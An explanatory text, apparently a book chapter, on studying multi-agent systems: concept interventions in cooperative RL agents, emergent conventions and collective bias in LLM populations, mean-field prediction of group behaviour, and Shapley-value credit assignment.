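A researcher can test whether an agent responds to its partner by changing what the agent registers about that partner. Grupen designed policies that make this possible. The workshop paper *Concept-Based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) presented an early version. Its co-authors included Omidshafiei and Been Kim, who had both worked on MOHBA.

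A concept bottleneck policy has two parts. The first part, $f$, turns agent $i$'s observation $o_i$ into estimates $\hat{c}_i$ of facts that a person has chosen and named. The second part chooses an action using only those estimates:

$$\hat{c}_i = f(o_i), \qquad a_i \sim \pi_i^{\text{act}}(a_i \mid \hat{c}_i)$$

Much of Grupen's work used Collaborative Cooking, a game in which two agents put tomatoes into a pot and deliver the soup. Each agent sees only a five-by-five window of squares. The named facts include each agent's position and direction, whether it is holding a tomato, a dish or soup, and the cooking progress.

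During training, the simulator supplies the true values. The loss combines the usual loss from reinforcement learning with a penalty for wrong estimates:

$$L = L_{RL} + \lambda L_C$$

The weight $\lambda$ has to be fairly small. With values up to 0.5, the policies earned about as much reward as ordinary ones. Above 0.75 they began to do worse, and at 5 or more their performance collapsed in every environment except the easiest kitchen, because training prioritised improving the estimates over doing the task.

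Once the agents are trained, the researcher can replace their estimates, as Grupen did in Capture the Flag. He calls this a concept intervention and usually measured its effect on reward:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r\big(s_t, \pi_i^{\text{act}}(\hat{c})\big)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r\big(s_t, \pi_i^{\text{act}}(\bar{c})\big)\Big]$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the replacement, which can be as simple as zero. We can therefore measure how a change inside one agent affects the whole team, which is one half of what the linked view requires.

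*Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes another method that makes agents predict an expert's concepts before acting. These predictions help explain the agents' behaviour, and the expert can correct wrong ones while the agents are running to improve their performance.

### What the interventions revealed

In one kitchen, both sides had their own ingredients and tools, so a pair could finish the task with or without cooperating. Grupen trained ten pairs and replaced each agent's estimates about its teammate. In one pair, an agent took tomatoes to the pot while its partner fetched dishes and delivered soup, and replacing their estimates caused what he calls a catastrophic drop in reward. In another, the agents worked on opposite sides of the kitchen, and the same intervention did no harm.

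Averaged over many trained pairs, the drop also indicates how much cooperation a layout demands:

| Kitchen | Is cooperation needed? | Reward after replacing estimates about the teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | No, each agent has its own supplies | Falls least, since only cooperating pairs suffer |
| Passable and asymmetric | No, but passing items across is most efficient | Falls a lot, but not to zero |
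| Impassable | Yes, items have to cross a divider | Falls to near zero for every pair |

Grupen next replaced the estimates about the teammate one at a time. Surprisingly, reward fell only when he replaced the direction the teammate was facing. An agent might fail because it has never encountered the replacement value. To check for this, he took the estimate the agent produced for its teammate's most common direction and shifted it to each of the four compass points. Reward fell whether or not the direction was familiar.

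Grupen also trained new agents with direction removed from the list of facts. They came to rely on whether the teammate was holding soup. He thinks this dependence on a single signal shows how brittle such teams are and is one reason agents often fail with new partners. The result is also a reason for caution about the method, because an intervention can identify only facts on the researcher's list, and a listed fact may stand in for something else. For example, the direction a teammate is facing may be useful mainly because it shows where the teammate is about to go.

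To find lazy agents, which contribute nothing to the team's reward, Grupen replaced an agent's estimates about itself, including its own position. When both agents were contributing, reward fell sharply. When one agent never moved, replacing its estimates changed nothing. When only one agent was productive but the two shared a workspace, reward fell slightly.

Grupen uses the size of the drop to measure how lazy an agent is. But the intermediate case suggests that an agent that has lost track of its own position may get in its partner's way. The drop would then measure the harm a disrupted agent can do as well as the good it normally does.

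In Capture the Flag, Grupen ran interventions at intervals during training. The red team was losing at checkpoint 45 and winning by checkpoint 55. The interventions at checkpoint 55 revealed the defender and attacker described earlier. Recordings of play confirmed those roles, showing one red agent staying at its base and holding off a blue attacker while the other fetched the blue flag. This is only one example, but two separate kinds of evidence support it.

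### Chains of dependence

A change to one agent can also affect another through a third. Grupen looked for such chains by comparing the results of many interventions. Each row of a table $X$ records what happened after one intervention, such as the average reward each agent then received. A regression tries to reproduce each row $X_{ij}$, for concept $j$ of agent $i$, from a few of the others:

$$\min_{\beta_{ij}} \| X_{ij} - X_{\setminus ij}\, \beta_{ij} \|_2^2 + \alpha \| \beta_{ij} \|_1$$

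The last part penalises large weights, which pushes most of them to zero. Any weight that remains becomes a link between two interventions.

Grupen illustrates this with a toy game. Agents 1 and 2 each earn 1 for pulling the correct one of two levers. If both succeed, agent 1 earns another 1 for choosing the correct door. Normally, agent 1 earns 2. If an intervention makes agent 2 pull a lever at random, the game ends early half the time and agent 1 earns 1.5 on average. Agent 1 also earns 1.5 on average if there are two doors and an intervention makes it choose between them at random. The method links these two interventions, and Grupen takes this to show that agent 1's choice of door depends on agent 2's lever.

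The link means only that the two interventions have similar effects, and a researcher still has to work out why. With ten doors, choosing at random would leave agent 1 with 1.1 instead of 1.5, so the similarity would be weaker even though agent 1 would need agent 2's help just as much.

The method was more informative in Clean Up, the game with the apples and the polluted river. Under intervention, the rewards of agents 1 and 2 rose and fell together, and both agents stood idle more often and were closer together. No link connected either agent's estimates about the other, even though their behaviour looked like coordination. However, agent 1's estimate of the position of the nearest pollution was strongly linked to its estimate of the direction agent 4 was facing. The same link appeared when Grupen used idle time or the distance between agents in place of reward.

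Grupen's explanation is that agent 4 regularly left its patch to clean the river, and apples then grew where it had been. Agent 1 used its estimates of agent 4's direction and the pollution to time its move to that patch. When Grupen disrupted either estimate, agent 1 collided with agent 2. The rewards of agents 1 and 2 were connected because one was in the other's way, not because they were working together. An account of agent 2 alone would miss that it lost reward because of agent 1's estimate of what agent 4 was doing.

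### Leakage and the cost of labels

All of these results assume that an estimate represents the fact it is named after, but it might also carry other information. For instance, if a network estimates a pot's position as 3.02 on some occasions and 3.04 on others, the small difference could encode other information that helps the second part of the policy choose an action. Researchers call this concept leakage.

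To test for a hidden code, Grupen replaced every estimate in the Clean Up agents with the true value, which would remove any such code. If the agents had depended heavily on one, their reward should have fallen a lot, but it fell only slightly. He concludes that there may be some leakage but that the estimates mostly mean what they should. The small drop could also have occurred without leakage, because the second part of each policy had learned to work with imperfect estimates rather than true values.

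A comparison in the basic kitchen gives further support. Grupen trained some policies so that only the penalty for wrong answers, and not the reward, shaped their estimates. These policies did about as well as the others, so any influence of the reward on the estimates was not needed for good performance in that kitchen.

The greater drawback is that a person has to choose the facts in advance, and their true values have to be available throughout training. Getting these values is easy in a grid world because the simulator already stores every position. A team of physical robots would need sensors or human labels. Some useful facts, such as whether a teammate is about to turn back, may have no obvious true value to record. Grupen suggests that future methods could learn the relevant concepts automatically.

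The method also cannot explain a team that somebody else has trained, because the team's networks would lack the bottleneck. MOHBA could analyse OpenAI's trained hide-and-seek agents, but the number of clusters it finds depends partly on the researcher's choices. The main clusters reappeared under different settings, though in the cheetah task longer latents tended to produce more clusters.

### Motor skill and teamwork in the same players

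Team behaviour can also be linked to the movement of individual joints. In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021) trained simulated players for two-a-side matches lasting 45 seconds. Every 30 milliseconds, each player set target positions for 56 joints. The players first learned to imitate recordings of human movement, then practised drills such as dribbling and shooting, and finally played full matches in which teammates shared the reward for a goal.

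The researchers measured the same players at several levels, partly using statistics from professional sports analysis. Play developed from individual efforts into passing, defensive positioning and moving into space. Players that did better in matches tended to have more robust movement, better teamwork and internal activations that predicted what the other players would do.

A pass can fail because the two players had different plans or because the passer kicked badly. Liu and colleagues point out that success depends on both a shared understanding of the situation and precise movement. A statistic such as the number of completed passes therefore reflects both. They found that movement skill and teamwork correlate with winning, but these correlations alone cannot show how much each contributes.

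### What observation and intervention can establish

Observation is enough to show what a team does, which individual behaviours make it up, and when these changed during training. It also requires little access to the agents. Interventions can show whether an agent's behaviour depends on a particular fact about another agent, and what the team loses when the agent has that fact wrong.

In the region game, for example, records of play may not show whether a pair avoids (B,B) by checking each other's position or by fixed habit. Replacing agent 1's estimate of its partner's position could reduce the reward in the first case but not in the second.

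Interventions can also miss what an agent depends on. If an agent can tell what its teammate is doing from either the direction the teammate faces or the soup it holds, replacing either estimate alone may have no effect, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the agent ignores both. Replacing every pair of estimates would catch this, but 20 estimates make 190 pairs. A drop in reward also reveals little about how the dependence arose, so a researcher needs records from training to study that.

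Grupen's interventions all change an individual's behaviour and measure the effect on the team. The linked view also requires knowing how an individual's behaviour would change if the team's did. MOHBA estimates which individual behaviours usually accompany a team behaviour, but no one can set a team's strategy directly and observe how its members adjust. A researcher could approximate this by swapping partners, using MOHBA's clusters to find a run that ended in (A,B) and another that ended in (B,A), then pairing agent 1 from the first with agent 0 from the second. Both agents are used to going to B. If agent 1 moves to A, it was responding to its partner in the original run, whereas if it stays at B and earns nothing, it was acting out of habit.

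## Can group behaviour be predicted from single agents?

Swapping an agent's partners can show that it responds to its co-player. If researchers measured that response completely in one agent, they might be able to calculate what a whole group would do without running the group. A methodological individualist would expect this to work, at least in principle, but *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* denies that it can.

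The best evidence so far comes from populations of language models. Their weights stay fixed during the experiments, so they adapt only through the information about earlier events in their prompts. This makes them simpler than agents that are still training, and lets researchers put the same model in the same situation hundreds of times.

### A naming game with no right answer

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) uses a naming game, which resembles the lever game with ten equal levers and many possible partners. Each group has 24 agents running on the same model. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent's prompt lists its last five interactions but doesn't mention that there is a group.

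The game does not reward agreement across the whole group, but the groups reached it anyway. With three of the four models, every agent was using the same letter after about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents also settled on one letter.

Some letters won far more often than others. To test whether the model favoured them from the start, the researchers asked isolated agents with empty memories for a first choice. When the list was the whole alphabet, agents overwhelmingly picked A first and the groups settled on A, so the agents' initial preference explained the result. But on the ten-letter list, which left out A, two of the models showed no significant initial preference, and their groups still favoured certain letters.

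To find the cause, the researchers cut the list to two letters, Q and M. Llama 3.1 70B picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 first choices, which is not significantly different from half. At its second interaction, it picked M 48.7% of the time, averaged over the four memories it could have by then. At its third, the figure was 56.3%. The table rearranges the data for this third choice.

| The agent's first two interactions | Picks M if its latest partner said M | Picks Q if its latest partner said Q |
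|---|---|---|
| Two mismatches | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| A match, then a mismatch | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| A mismatch, then a match | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Two matches | 99.9% | 98.9% |

An agent that treated the letters alike would have equal numbers in each row. The largest gap is in the top row. After two mismatches, the agent usually copies a partner who said M but copies a partner who said Q less than half the time. Agents therefore say M a little more often and match on it more often, and they almost always repeat a letter that has matched.

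Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that this collective bias is hard to deduce from isolated agents. They are right if "isolated" means having an empty memory. But the table shows how one agent responds to given memories, which a researcher can measure without running a group. The single agent was already biased in situations that a test with an empty memory doesn't include.

### Did the models already know the game?

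In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue instead that language models simply reproduce conventions from their training data, which includes text about coordination games. When they showed a model the prompt and asked about it, the model identified a coordination game, recommended repeating a choice after a success and predicted rapid agreement. They also consider the agreement trivial, because agents keep a word that has just matched.

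Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) point out in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that the model was describing a two-player game. When they asked several models about this directly, five times each, every answer assumed a single opponent. The recommended strategy would also work badly in a group, because if each pair stuck with the first letter that matched, different pairs would stick with different letters and the group would never agree. Knowing the game also doesn't determine which letter should win, and the letters that groups favoured differed between models.

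The reply also cites experiments with committed minorities, agents that always use the letter the rest of the group has rejected. The share of committed agents needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and the letter. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter even with no committed agents present, which a model replaying a memorised result would not do.

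These are good arguments that the model didn't memorise the result, but weaker arguments that it didn't memorise a rule, such as "keep what worked, otherwise copy your partner". A model could have learned that rule from its training text, and the rule might well be enough to produce agreement. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that contamination is a real concern, but they don't think it would matter if agents had inferred part of such a rule from prior knowledge. The rule's origin hardly matters for predicting a group, because a researcher can measure how an agent responds to each memory in either case.

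### Bias that grows, appears or reverses

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) completed this measurement in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. The team includes all three researchers from the earlier study. They used four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and Qwen QwQ-32B) and eleven pairs of socially sensitive words, such as "her" and "his".

Each remembered interaction can take four forms, since the agent and its partner each said one of two words. An agent that remembers up to five interactions can therefore have $1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1024 = 1365$ different memories. For each memory, the researchers recorded the probability that the model would say each word. They could then simulate a group by sampling from these probabilities, without querying the model again. In three cases they also ran groups of real language-model agents, and the simulations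 closely matched them.

With groups of 24 and 1,000 runs for each combination of model and word pair, they found three kinds of difference between individual and collective bias:

| Effect of interaction | Example, in both Llama and GPT-4o groups |
|---|---|
| Amplifies a preference | Agents lean towards "Mexican" over "American", and groups choose it more often still |
| Creates a preference | Agents are neutral between "White" and "African", but groups favour "African" |
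| Reverses a preference | Agents lean towards "straight" over "gay", but groups favour "gay" |

Nearly the same first choices can also lead to opposite results. The four models had almost identical individual tendencies for "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi groups converged on "her", while groups of the other two models converged on "his".

Group size also affects which word wins. In a small group, a word that gets ahead by luck in the first few interactions can take over before differences in how agents respond affect the outcome. As the group grows, luck averages out, and above some size the same word wins every time. That size was 2 agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White". Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appears only in groups of six or more, so a safety test on pairs of agents would have missed it.

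### Calculating a large group from one agent's responses

For very large groups, Flint and colleagues replace the simulation with mean-field theory, a method that predicts a large population by letting each member respond to average conditions around it. Their equation tracks $x_k$, the fraction of agents whose current memory is $k$:

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = \sum_{i,j} P_k(i,j)\, x_i x_j \;-\; x_k$$

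The term $-x_k$ is the loss. Every interaction updates an agent's memory, so agents leave memory $k$ at a rate proportional to how many have it. The sum over every pair of memories is the gain. The product $x_i x_j$ is the chance that a random meeting brings together an agent with memory $i$ and an agent with memory $j$, and $P_k(i,j)$ is the chance that the first agent then has memory $k$. An agent whose memory stays the same counts as both leaving and arriving, so its contributions cancel.

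The measured responses determine $P_k(i,j)$. An agent with memory $i$ says the first word with probability $q_i$, so a meeting has four possible outcomes, with probabilities $q_i q_j$, $q_i(1-q_j)$, $(1-q_i)q_j$ and $(1-q_i)(1-q_j)$. Each outcome gives the first agent a particular new memory, and $P_k(i,j)$ is the probability of the outcome that leads to $k$, or zero if no outcome does.

A simplified case shows how an unbiased first choice can lead to a certain winner. Suppose that agents remember only their latest interaction and always repeat a word that has just matched. After a mismatch, an agent copies its partner with probability $c_M$ if the partner said M and $c_Q$ if the partner said Q. Let $p$ be the chance that a random agent says M. A share $p^2$ of agents have just matched on M and will say it again. A share $p(1-p)$ said Q and heard M, and they switch with probability $c_M$.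 Another $p(1-p)$ said M and heard Q, and they stay with M with probability $1-c_Q$. Adding these and subtracting the loss gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -p + p^2 + p(1-p)(c_M + 1 - c_Q) = (c_M - c_Q)\,p(1-p)$$

The first choice enters this equation only as the starting value of $p$. If $c_M = 0.9$ and $c_Q = 0.8$, a large group that starts with fair coin tosses will always end up using M. M reaches 95% after about 29 units of time, where one unit gives each agent one new memory on average. Testing the agent with an empty memory would have shown no bias.

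In this example, agreement on M is stable because a few agents who stray to Q soon return, while agreement on Q is unstable because a few uses of M would spread. Longer memories allow other patterns. For Phi, agreement on either word was stable for all eleven pairs, so the word the group settles on depends on where it starts. For Llama with "less" and "more", agreement on neither word was stable. The equation then predicts a lasting mixture, and large simulated groups did fail to agree.

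### Two of ten contacts, or twenty of a hundred

Any agent in the naming game can meet any other, but agents on a social network see only their own contacts, and some have many more contacts than others. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) studies how posts spread among 1,000 such agents, all running on Mistral 7B, a small open model. A prompt shows the agent a political post, tells it that $m$ of the $k$ accounts it follows support the post, and asks whether it will share the post too. A few randomly chosen agents share first. The others decide again whenever another of their contacts shares, with no memory of earlier decisions.

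The researchers measured one agent's response, $f(m,k)$, by asking it the same question 200 times for each combination of $m$ and $k$. The response depends on the number of contacts as well as the fraction who have shared. An agent shares at most 1% of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts have shared, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 have. An agent with 20 contacts becomes more likely than not to share when about 30% of them have done so, while one with 152 contacts reaches that point at about 10%.

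An agent may get several chances to share, so the probability that it has shared by the time $m$ contacts have is one minus the probability that it declined every time:

$$F(m,k) = 1 - \prod_{m'=1}^{m} \big(1 - f(m',k)\big)$$

If the chances are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 with one, two and three sharing contacts, then $F = 1 - 0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.748$.

Mean-field theory then finds how far the post spreads. Let $u$ be the probability that the agent at the end of a random link shares, $\rho_0$ the fraction of agents that share at the start, and $w_k$ the chance that a link leads to an agent with $k$ contacts. At the end of the cascade,

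$$u = \rho_0 + (1-\rho_0)\sum_k w_k A_k(u)$$

where $A_k(u)$ is the average of $F(m,k)$ when each of the agent's other contacts shares with probability $u$. The agent at the end of the link either shared at the start or was persuaded by its other contacts. Putting in $u = 0$ and recalculating until the value stops changing gives the point where the cascade ends.

These predictions agreed well with the full simulations on three kinds of network, including on how many agents had to share a post at the start for it to reach most of the population. Baumann and Starnini then repeated the calculation with an average response that depended on the fraction of contacts who shared the post but not on their number. On a network with a few highly connected hubs, this version predicted that every post would spread widely even if almost no agents shared it at the start. In the full simulations, 6% to 15%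 of agents had to share at the start.

The average fails there because it gives every number of contacts equal weight, however few agents have that number. Only 11% of agents on this network have ten or more contacts, but such agents account for 94% of the average. The average therefore mostly reflects the behaviour of hubs, which share when a small fraction of their contacts have shared, and it doesn't fit agents with three or four contacts.

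The average can also underestimate how far a post spreads. When one of an agent's three contacts has shared a post about gun rights, the agent shares it 82% of the time, but the average rate when one-third of contacts have shared is 45%. On a sparse network, where most agents have few contacts, the average fails to predict a cascade that reaches most of the population. Weighting the average by how many agents have each number of contacts does not remove the error.

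The success of the full measurement is less surprising than the failure of the average, because these agents have no memory and see only the post and two numbers, so a complete table of their responses fully describes them. Even so, two of the four posts spread slightly earlier than the measured responses predicted. It isn't obvious why, since the agents answered the same prompts in both cases.

### Testing an agent in the situations a group creates

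Flint et al. and Baumann and Starnini both predicted group behaviour using only a single agent's responses, the rules for who meets or follows whom, and the starting conditions, although they present their results as warnings against relying on tests of single agents. Predictions failed when the tests used an empty memory or mixed agents with different numbers of contacts. Testing a single agent may therefore be enough, but only if the tests cover the situations the group creates.

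This supports the individualist's view that prediction is possible. Prediction works even when there is synergy between agents, because the calculation combines their choices. But the researcher has to know which situations to test, and those depend on the group. For example, an agent has 152 contacts only because the network has hubs. The method also takes many queries. Baumann and Starnini needed about two million for each post, and that number grows with the square of the largest number of contacts.

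More complex agents would respond to more than two numbers. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026), agents debated a philosophical puzzle in pairs. Telling them what their neighbours thought changed how they revised their opinions, and the effect differed between the two models. A complete table for such agents would have to cover their neighbours' opinions and perhaps the arguments.

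One way round this is to learn the responses from groups. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) ran about 10,000 groups of 32 agents that exchanged written messages about mathematics problems and political statements. Each agent had its own persona or area of expertise. They fitted a simple model from physics, in which each agent has its own leaning and is influenced by its contacts. Given the agents' first opinions, the model predicted how opinions would change on questions and types of network it had not been fitted to. This shows that groups of varied agents can be predictable, but because the model was fitted to changes of opinion inside groups, it doesn't show that data from single agents would be enough to predict them.

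Mixing different agents can also change the result itself. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, starts from a similar model of identical agents, in which the average opinion $s$, between −1 and 1, changes from one round to the next as

$$s_{t+1} = \tanh\big[\beta (J s_t + h)\big]$$

Here $J$ is how strongly agents conform, $h$ is their initial bias, and $\beta$ is high when their answers contain little randomness. With a slight bias of $\beta h = 0.05$ and an even initial split, the average opinion settles at about 0.10 if $\beta J = 0.5$, but climbs to about 0.88 if $\beta J = 1.5$. The critical value between them is $\beta J = 1$. Okawa found that the change is more gradual in small groups and that mixing different agents suppresses the biased consensus. A prediction based on one typical agent could therefore exaggerate the bias of a mixed group.

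### When the agents keep learning

In all of these studies, the model's weights are fixed, so its table of responses stays the same, whereas an agent in training has no fixed table. *Emergence of linguistic conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2018) treats language as the product of a signalling game in which a speaker sends a signal, a hearer acts on it, and the payoff may influence what both do later. Each agent's experiences in the group then change how it responds to later ones, and its learning target shifts as its partners learn.

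Mean-field theory could still apply in principle. The researcher would treat the weights as part of the agent's state, alongside its memory, and measure how each experience changes them. A researcher can test 1,365 memories one by one, but a network has far too many possible weights for that. A few summary measurements might be enough for a simple game, but in hide-and-seek it would be hard even to list the relevant situations in advance. For example, a researcher testing a new seeker would probably not have thought to include a locked shelter and a box the seeker could ride.

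A naming game among learning agents would be a manageable way to test this. Each agent could be a small network that remembers a few interactions and updates its weights after every hundred games. Before running any groups, a researcher would train copies of one agent against scripted partners that choose M 10% of the time, 20% of the time and so on. Some of these partners would change partway through. The researcher would measure each copy's response to every memory at regular intervals to see how the responses change with experience.

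The researcher would then predict, for groups of 2, 24 and 200 agents, how often each word wins and how long agreement takes. Baumann and Starnini suggest refining the description of an agent step by step until prediction and simulation agree. Here the steps could be:

| Information used for the prediction | What it would mean if this were the first to succeed |
|---|---|
| An untrained agent's first choices | Testing an agent alone is enough |
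| An untrained agent's response to every memory | Further learning makes little difference |
| Those responses, and how they change with scripted partners | Single agents are enough if the researcher also measures how they learn |
| Records of other groups of learning agents | The researcher has to observe groups |

No method could predict the chance variation in a particular run, so a prediction should count as successful if it is as close to the real groups as a second batch of real groups would be. The test should also use group sizes and payoffs that do not appear in the records used for the last prediction. Otherwise, that prediction could succeed by repeating what earlier groups did.

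## Can a joint outcome be divided among the agents?

A researcher who can predict exactly what a team will do may still not know how much each agent contributed to the result. Knowing this would help a training algorithm reinforce the right agents' behaviour, an operator identify the weakest robot to replace, and investigators determine which agent caused an accident.

The simplest approach is removal, which means taking one agent out and seeing how much worse the team does. Let $v(S)$ be the outcome when only the agents in $S$ take part. Game theorists call $S$ a coalition, meaning any subset of the agents, considered as acting without the rest. If $N$ is the full team, agent $i$'s removal score is

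$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

Removal scores work well when the agents don't affect each other. If three robots deliver 5, 3 and 2 parcels on separate routes, their scores are 5, 3 and 2, which add up to the team's total of 10. But the scores may not add up to the total when the value of one agent's work depends on what the others do.

### Two cases in which removal fails

Suppose that three robots push a stalled cart and any two of them are strong enough to move it. Moving the cart is worth 1, so $v(S) = 1$ if $S$ contains at least two robots and 0 otherwise. Removing robot 1 leaves two robots, which still move the cart:

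$$v(\{1,2,3\}) - v(\{2,3\}) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

The same is true of the other two. All three robots score 0, although the cart moved and nothing else was pushing it.

Now suppose that there are only two robots and the cart needs both. Removing either one leaves the cart where it is:

$$v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\}) = 1 - 0 = 1$$

Each robot scores 1, so the scores add up to 2 even though the outcome is worth only 1.

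In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a division that avoids both problems. Imagine assembling the team one agent at a time, and credit each agent with whatever its arrival adds. An agent's Shapley value is this marginal contribution averaged over all orders in which the team could be assembled. Three robots can arrive in six orders, and the cart starts to move when the second one arrives:

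| Order of arrival | Robot that gets the credit |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 |

Each robot gets the credit in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

The general formula groups together all the orders in which the same agents arrive before agent $i$. With $n$ agents in total,

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

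The agents in $S$ can arrive in $|S|!$ orders and those who come after $i$ in $(n-|S|-1)!$ orders, so the fraction is the chance that exactly the agents in $S$ arrive before $i$. In the three-robot case, robot 1 makes a difference only if $S$ is $\{2\}$ or $\{3\}$. Each of these has weight $1!\,1!/3! = 1/6$, so robot 1's Shapley value is 1/3. When there are only two robots and the cart needs both, robot 1 adds 0 if it arrives first and 1 if it arrives second. Each order has weight 1/2, so robot 1's Shapley value is 1/2.

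The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole outcome (strictly, to the difference between the outcome with the full team and the outcome with nobody).
- Symmetry: two agents that add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- Null player: an agent that never adds anything gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the outcome is the sum of two separate outcomes, each agent's share is the sum of its shares in the two.

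In both cart examples, efficiency and symmetry are enough, because identical robots must split 1 equally. Additivity extends the result to teams of unequal agents by breaking any outcome into simpler ones that each need every member of some group. Write $u_{12}$ for an outcome worth 1 if robots 1 and 2 are both present and 0 otherwise, and similarly for other groups. The three-robot case is then

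$$v = u_{12} + u_{13} + u_{23} - 2u_{123}$$

With any two robots present, one of the first three terms is 1 and the rest are 0. With all three present, the total is $3 - 2 = 1$. Robot 1's shares of the four terms are 1/2, 1/2, 0 (it is a null player in $u_{23}$) and 1/3, so its share of $v$ is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 + 0 - 2 \cdot \tfrac13 = \tfrac13$, as before.

### What the calculation assumes

To obtain $v(S)$ for trained agents, a researcher has to run the team without some of its members, and must first decide what will replace them.

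In the region game, a pair with agent 0 settled in A and agent 1 in B earns a reward of 1 per step. An absent agent could either stay outside the circles or choose between A and B with a fair coin toss. The table gives the reward per step in both cases and the resulting shares.

| | Absent agents stay outside | Absent agents toss a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Neither agent present | 0 | 0.75 |
| Only agent 0 present | 0 | 1 |
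| Only agent 1 present | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both present | 1 | 1 |
| Agent 0's Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Agent 1's Shapley value | 0.5 | −0.125 |

In the right-hand column, only 0.25 is left to divide because two coin-tossing agents would already earn 0.75. Agent 1's share is negative because, when the partner is unreliable, always going to B is worse on average than tossing a coin. Both columns are correct, but they compare the agents with different replacements, so a Shapley value means little unless the researcher also reports which replacement was used.

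A researcher must also choose whether the other agents may adapt. Suppose the researcher replaces agent 0 with an agent that always goes to B. If agent 1's actions stay the same, both agents end up in B and the reward falls to 0, so agent 0 seems to have contributed everything. If agent 1 instead follows its policy, and that policy is to go to A when its partner isn't there, the reward stays at 1 and agent 0 seems to have contributed nothing. The researcher could also retrain agent 1 with the new partner, but that would show whether the team could manage without agent 0 rather than how much agent 0 contributed in the original game.

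Removal can also penalise a team for its conventions. The SAD agents in Hanabi lost 21.45 points, on average, when they played with partners from other runs. If such a partner serves as the replacement, the removal method makes each player worth 21.45 points and the pair worth 42.90, far more than it scored. Yet the replacement had learned to play just as well with its own partner. (Grupen's test for lazy agents has a similar weakness.)

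Another problem is that $n$ agents can form $2^n$ coalitions, which is 1,024 for ten agents and over a billion for thirty. Each coalition may need many runs because the environment and the policies involve chance. Researchers therefore usually sample the orders at random. In the three-robot case, 100 random orders would estimate each robot's value with a standard error of about 0.05, which is enough to show that the robots contribute about equally but not to detect small differences.

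### Credit without a reward

*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* adapts Shapley values to teams that have finished training. The researchers treat each time step as if the agents moved one after another in a random order. They measure how much each agent's move changes the situation for the agents yet to move. Averaging over many steps and orders gives the agent's "intended cooperation value".

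One version measures the change in a value function, the network's own estimate of future reward. Other versions need only the policies. Decision certainty, for example, is the gap between the highest possible entropy and the actual entropy of an agent's policy:

$$\log|\mathcal{A}^j| - H(\pi^j)$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}^j|$ is the number of actions open to agent $j$. If a teammate used to choose evenly among five actions and now takes one of them 96% of the time, its certainty rises from 0 to 1.39, and the agent whose move caused the change gets the credit. Another version measures whether agents would act alike if they swapped places.

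The researchers tested how well certainty could stand in for value in a foraging game where all the agents have to surround the same apple and pick it up at the same moment. When one agent moved into position below an apple, its teammates became more certain where to go and everyone's estimated value rose. The two measures also agreed fairly well over 500 episodes.

Certainty and estimated value agreed less well in a game of tag. As predators approached, the prey became more certain what to do, presumably because they had to flee, while their estimated value fell. The predators did better by keeping their options open. In simulated football, teammates made the striker more decisive just before one goal, but over 50 episodes no player had a noticeable average effect on the player with the ball. A rise in certainty can therefore mean that an agent has helped a co-player or cornered it, and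 someone who knows the game has to judge which.

Unlike ordinary Shapley values, the method's credits need not add up to the team's return, because it credits agents only for their effects on others. It also assumes that each agent's move changes only that agent's part of the state, which would be wrong for robots that push one another.

### Effects that pass through other agents

An action can matter solely because of how somebody else responds to it. In the game with the cat and the dog, Alice's signal has no direct effect on the reward. Suppose the pet is a cat, Alice turns the signal on, and Bob guesses "cat", which earns the pair 10. Had she left it off, Bob would have guessed "dog" and the pair would have lost 10. The signal therefore makes a difference of 20 if Bob can respond to it, but none if his guess is held fixed.

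In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) define a measure of how much of an action's effect passes through a chosen set of agents. They keep the original action but make those agents act as they would have if the action had been different. In the example, Alice still turns the signal on, but Bob guesses "dog". The pair's reward falls by the full 20, so the entire effect passes through Bob.

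The direct effect and the effect through others don't always add up to the total effect. Suppose that in the region game, agent 0 is in B, agent 1 is in A, and agent 1 goes to B only when agent 0 is in A. The table shows what would happen if agent 0 moved to A.

| What changes | Resulting positions | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 0 moves and agent 1 responds | (A,B) | 0 |
| Agent 0 moves and agent 1 stays put | (A,A) | 0 |
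| Agent 0 stays put, but agent 1 acts as if it had moved | (B,B) | −1 |

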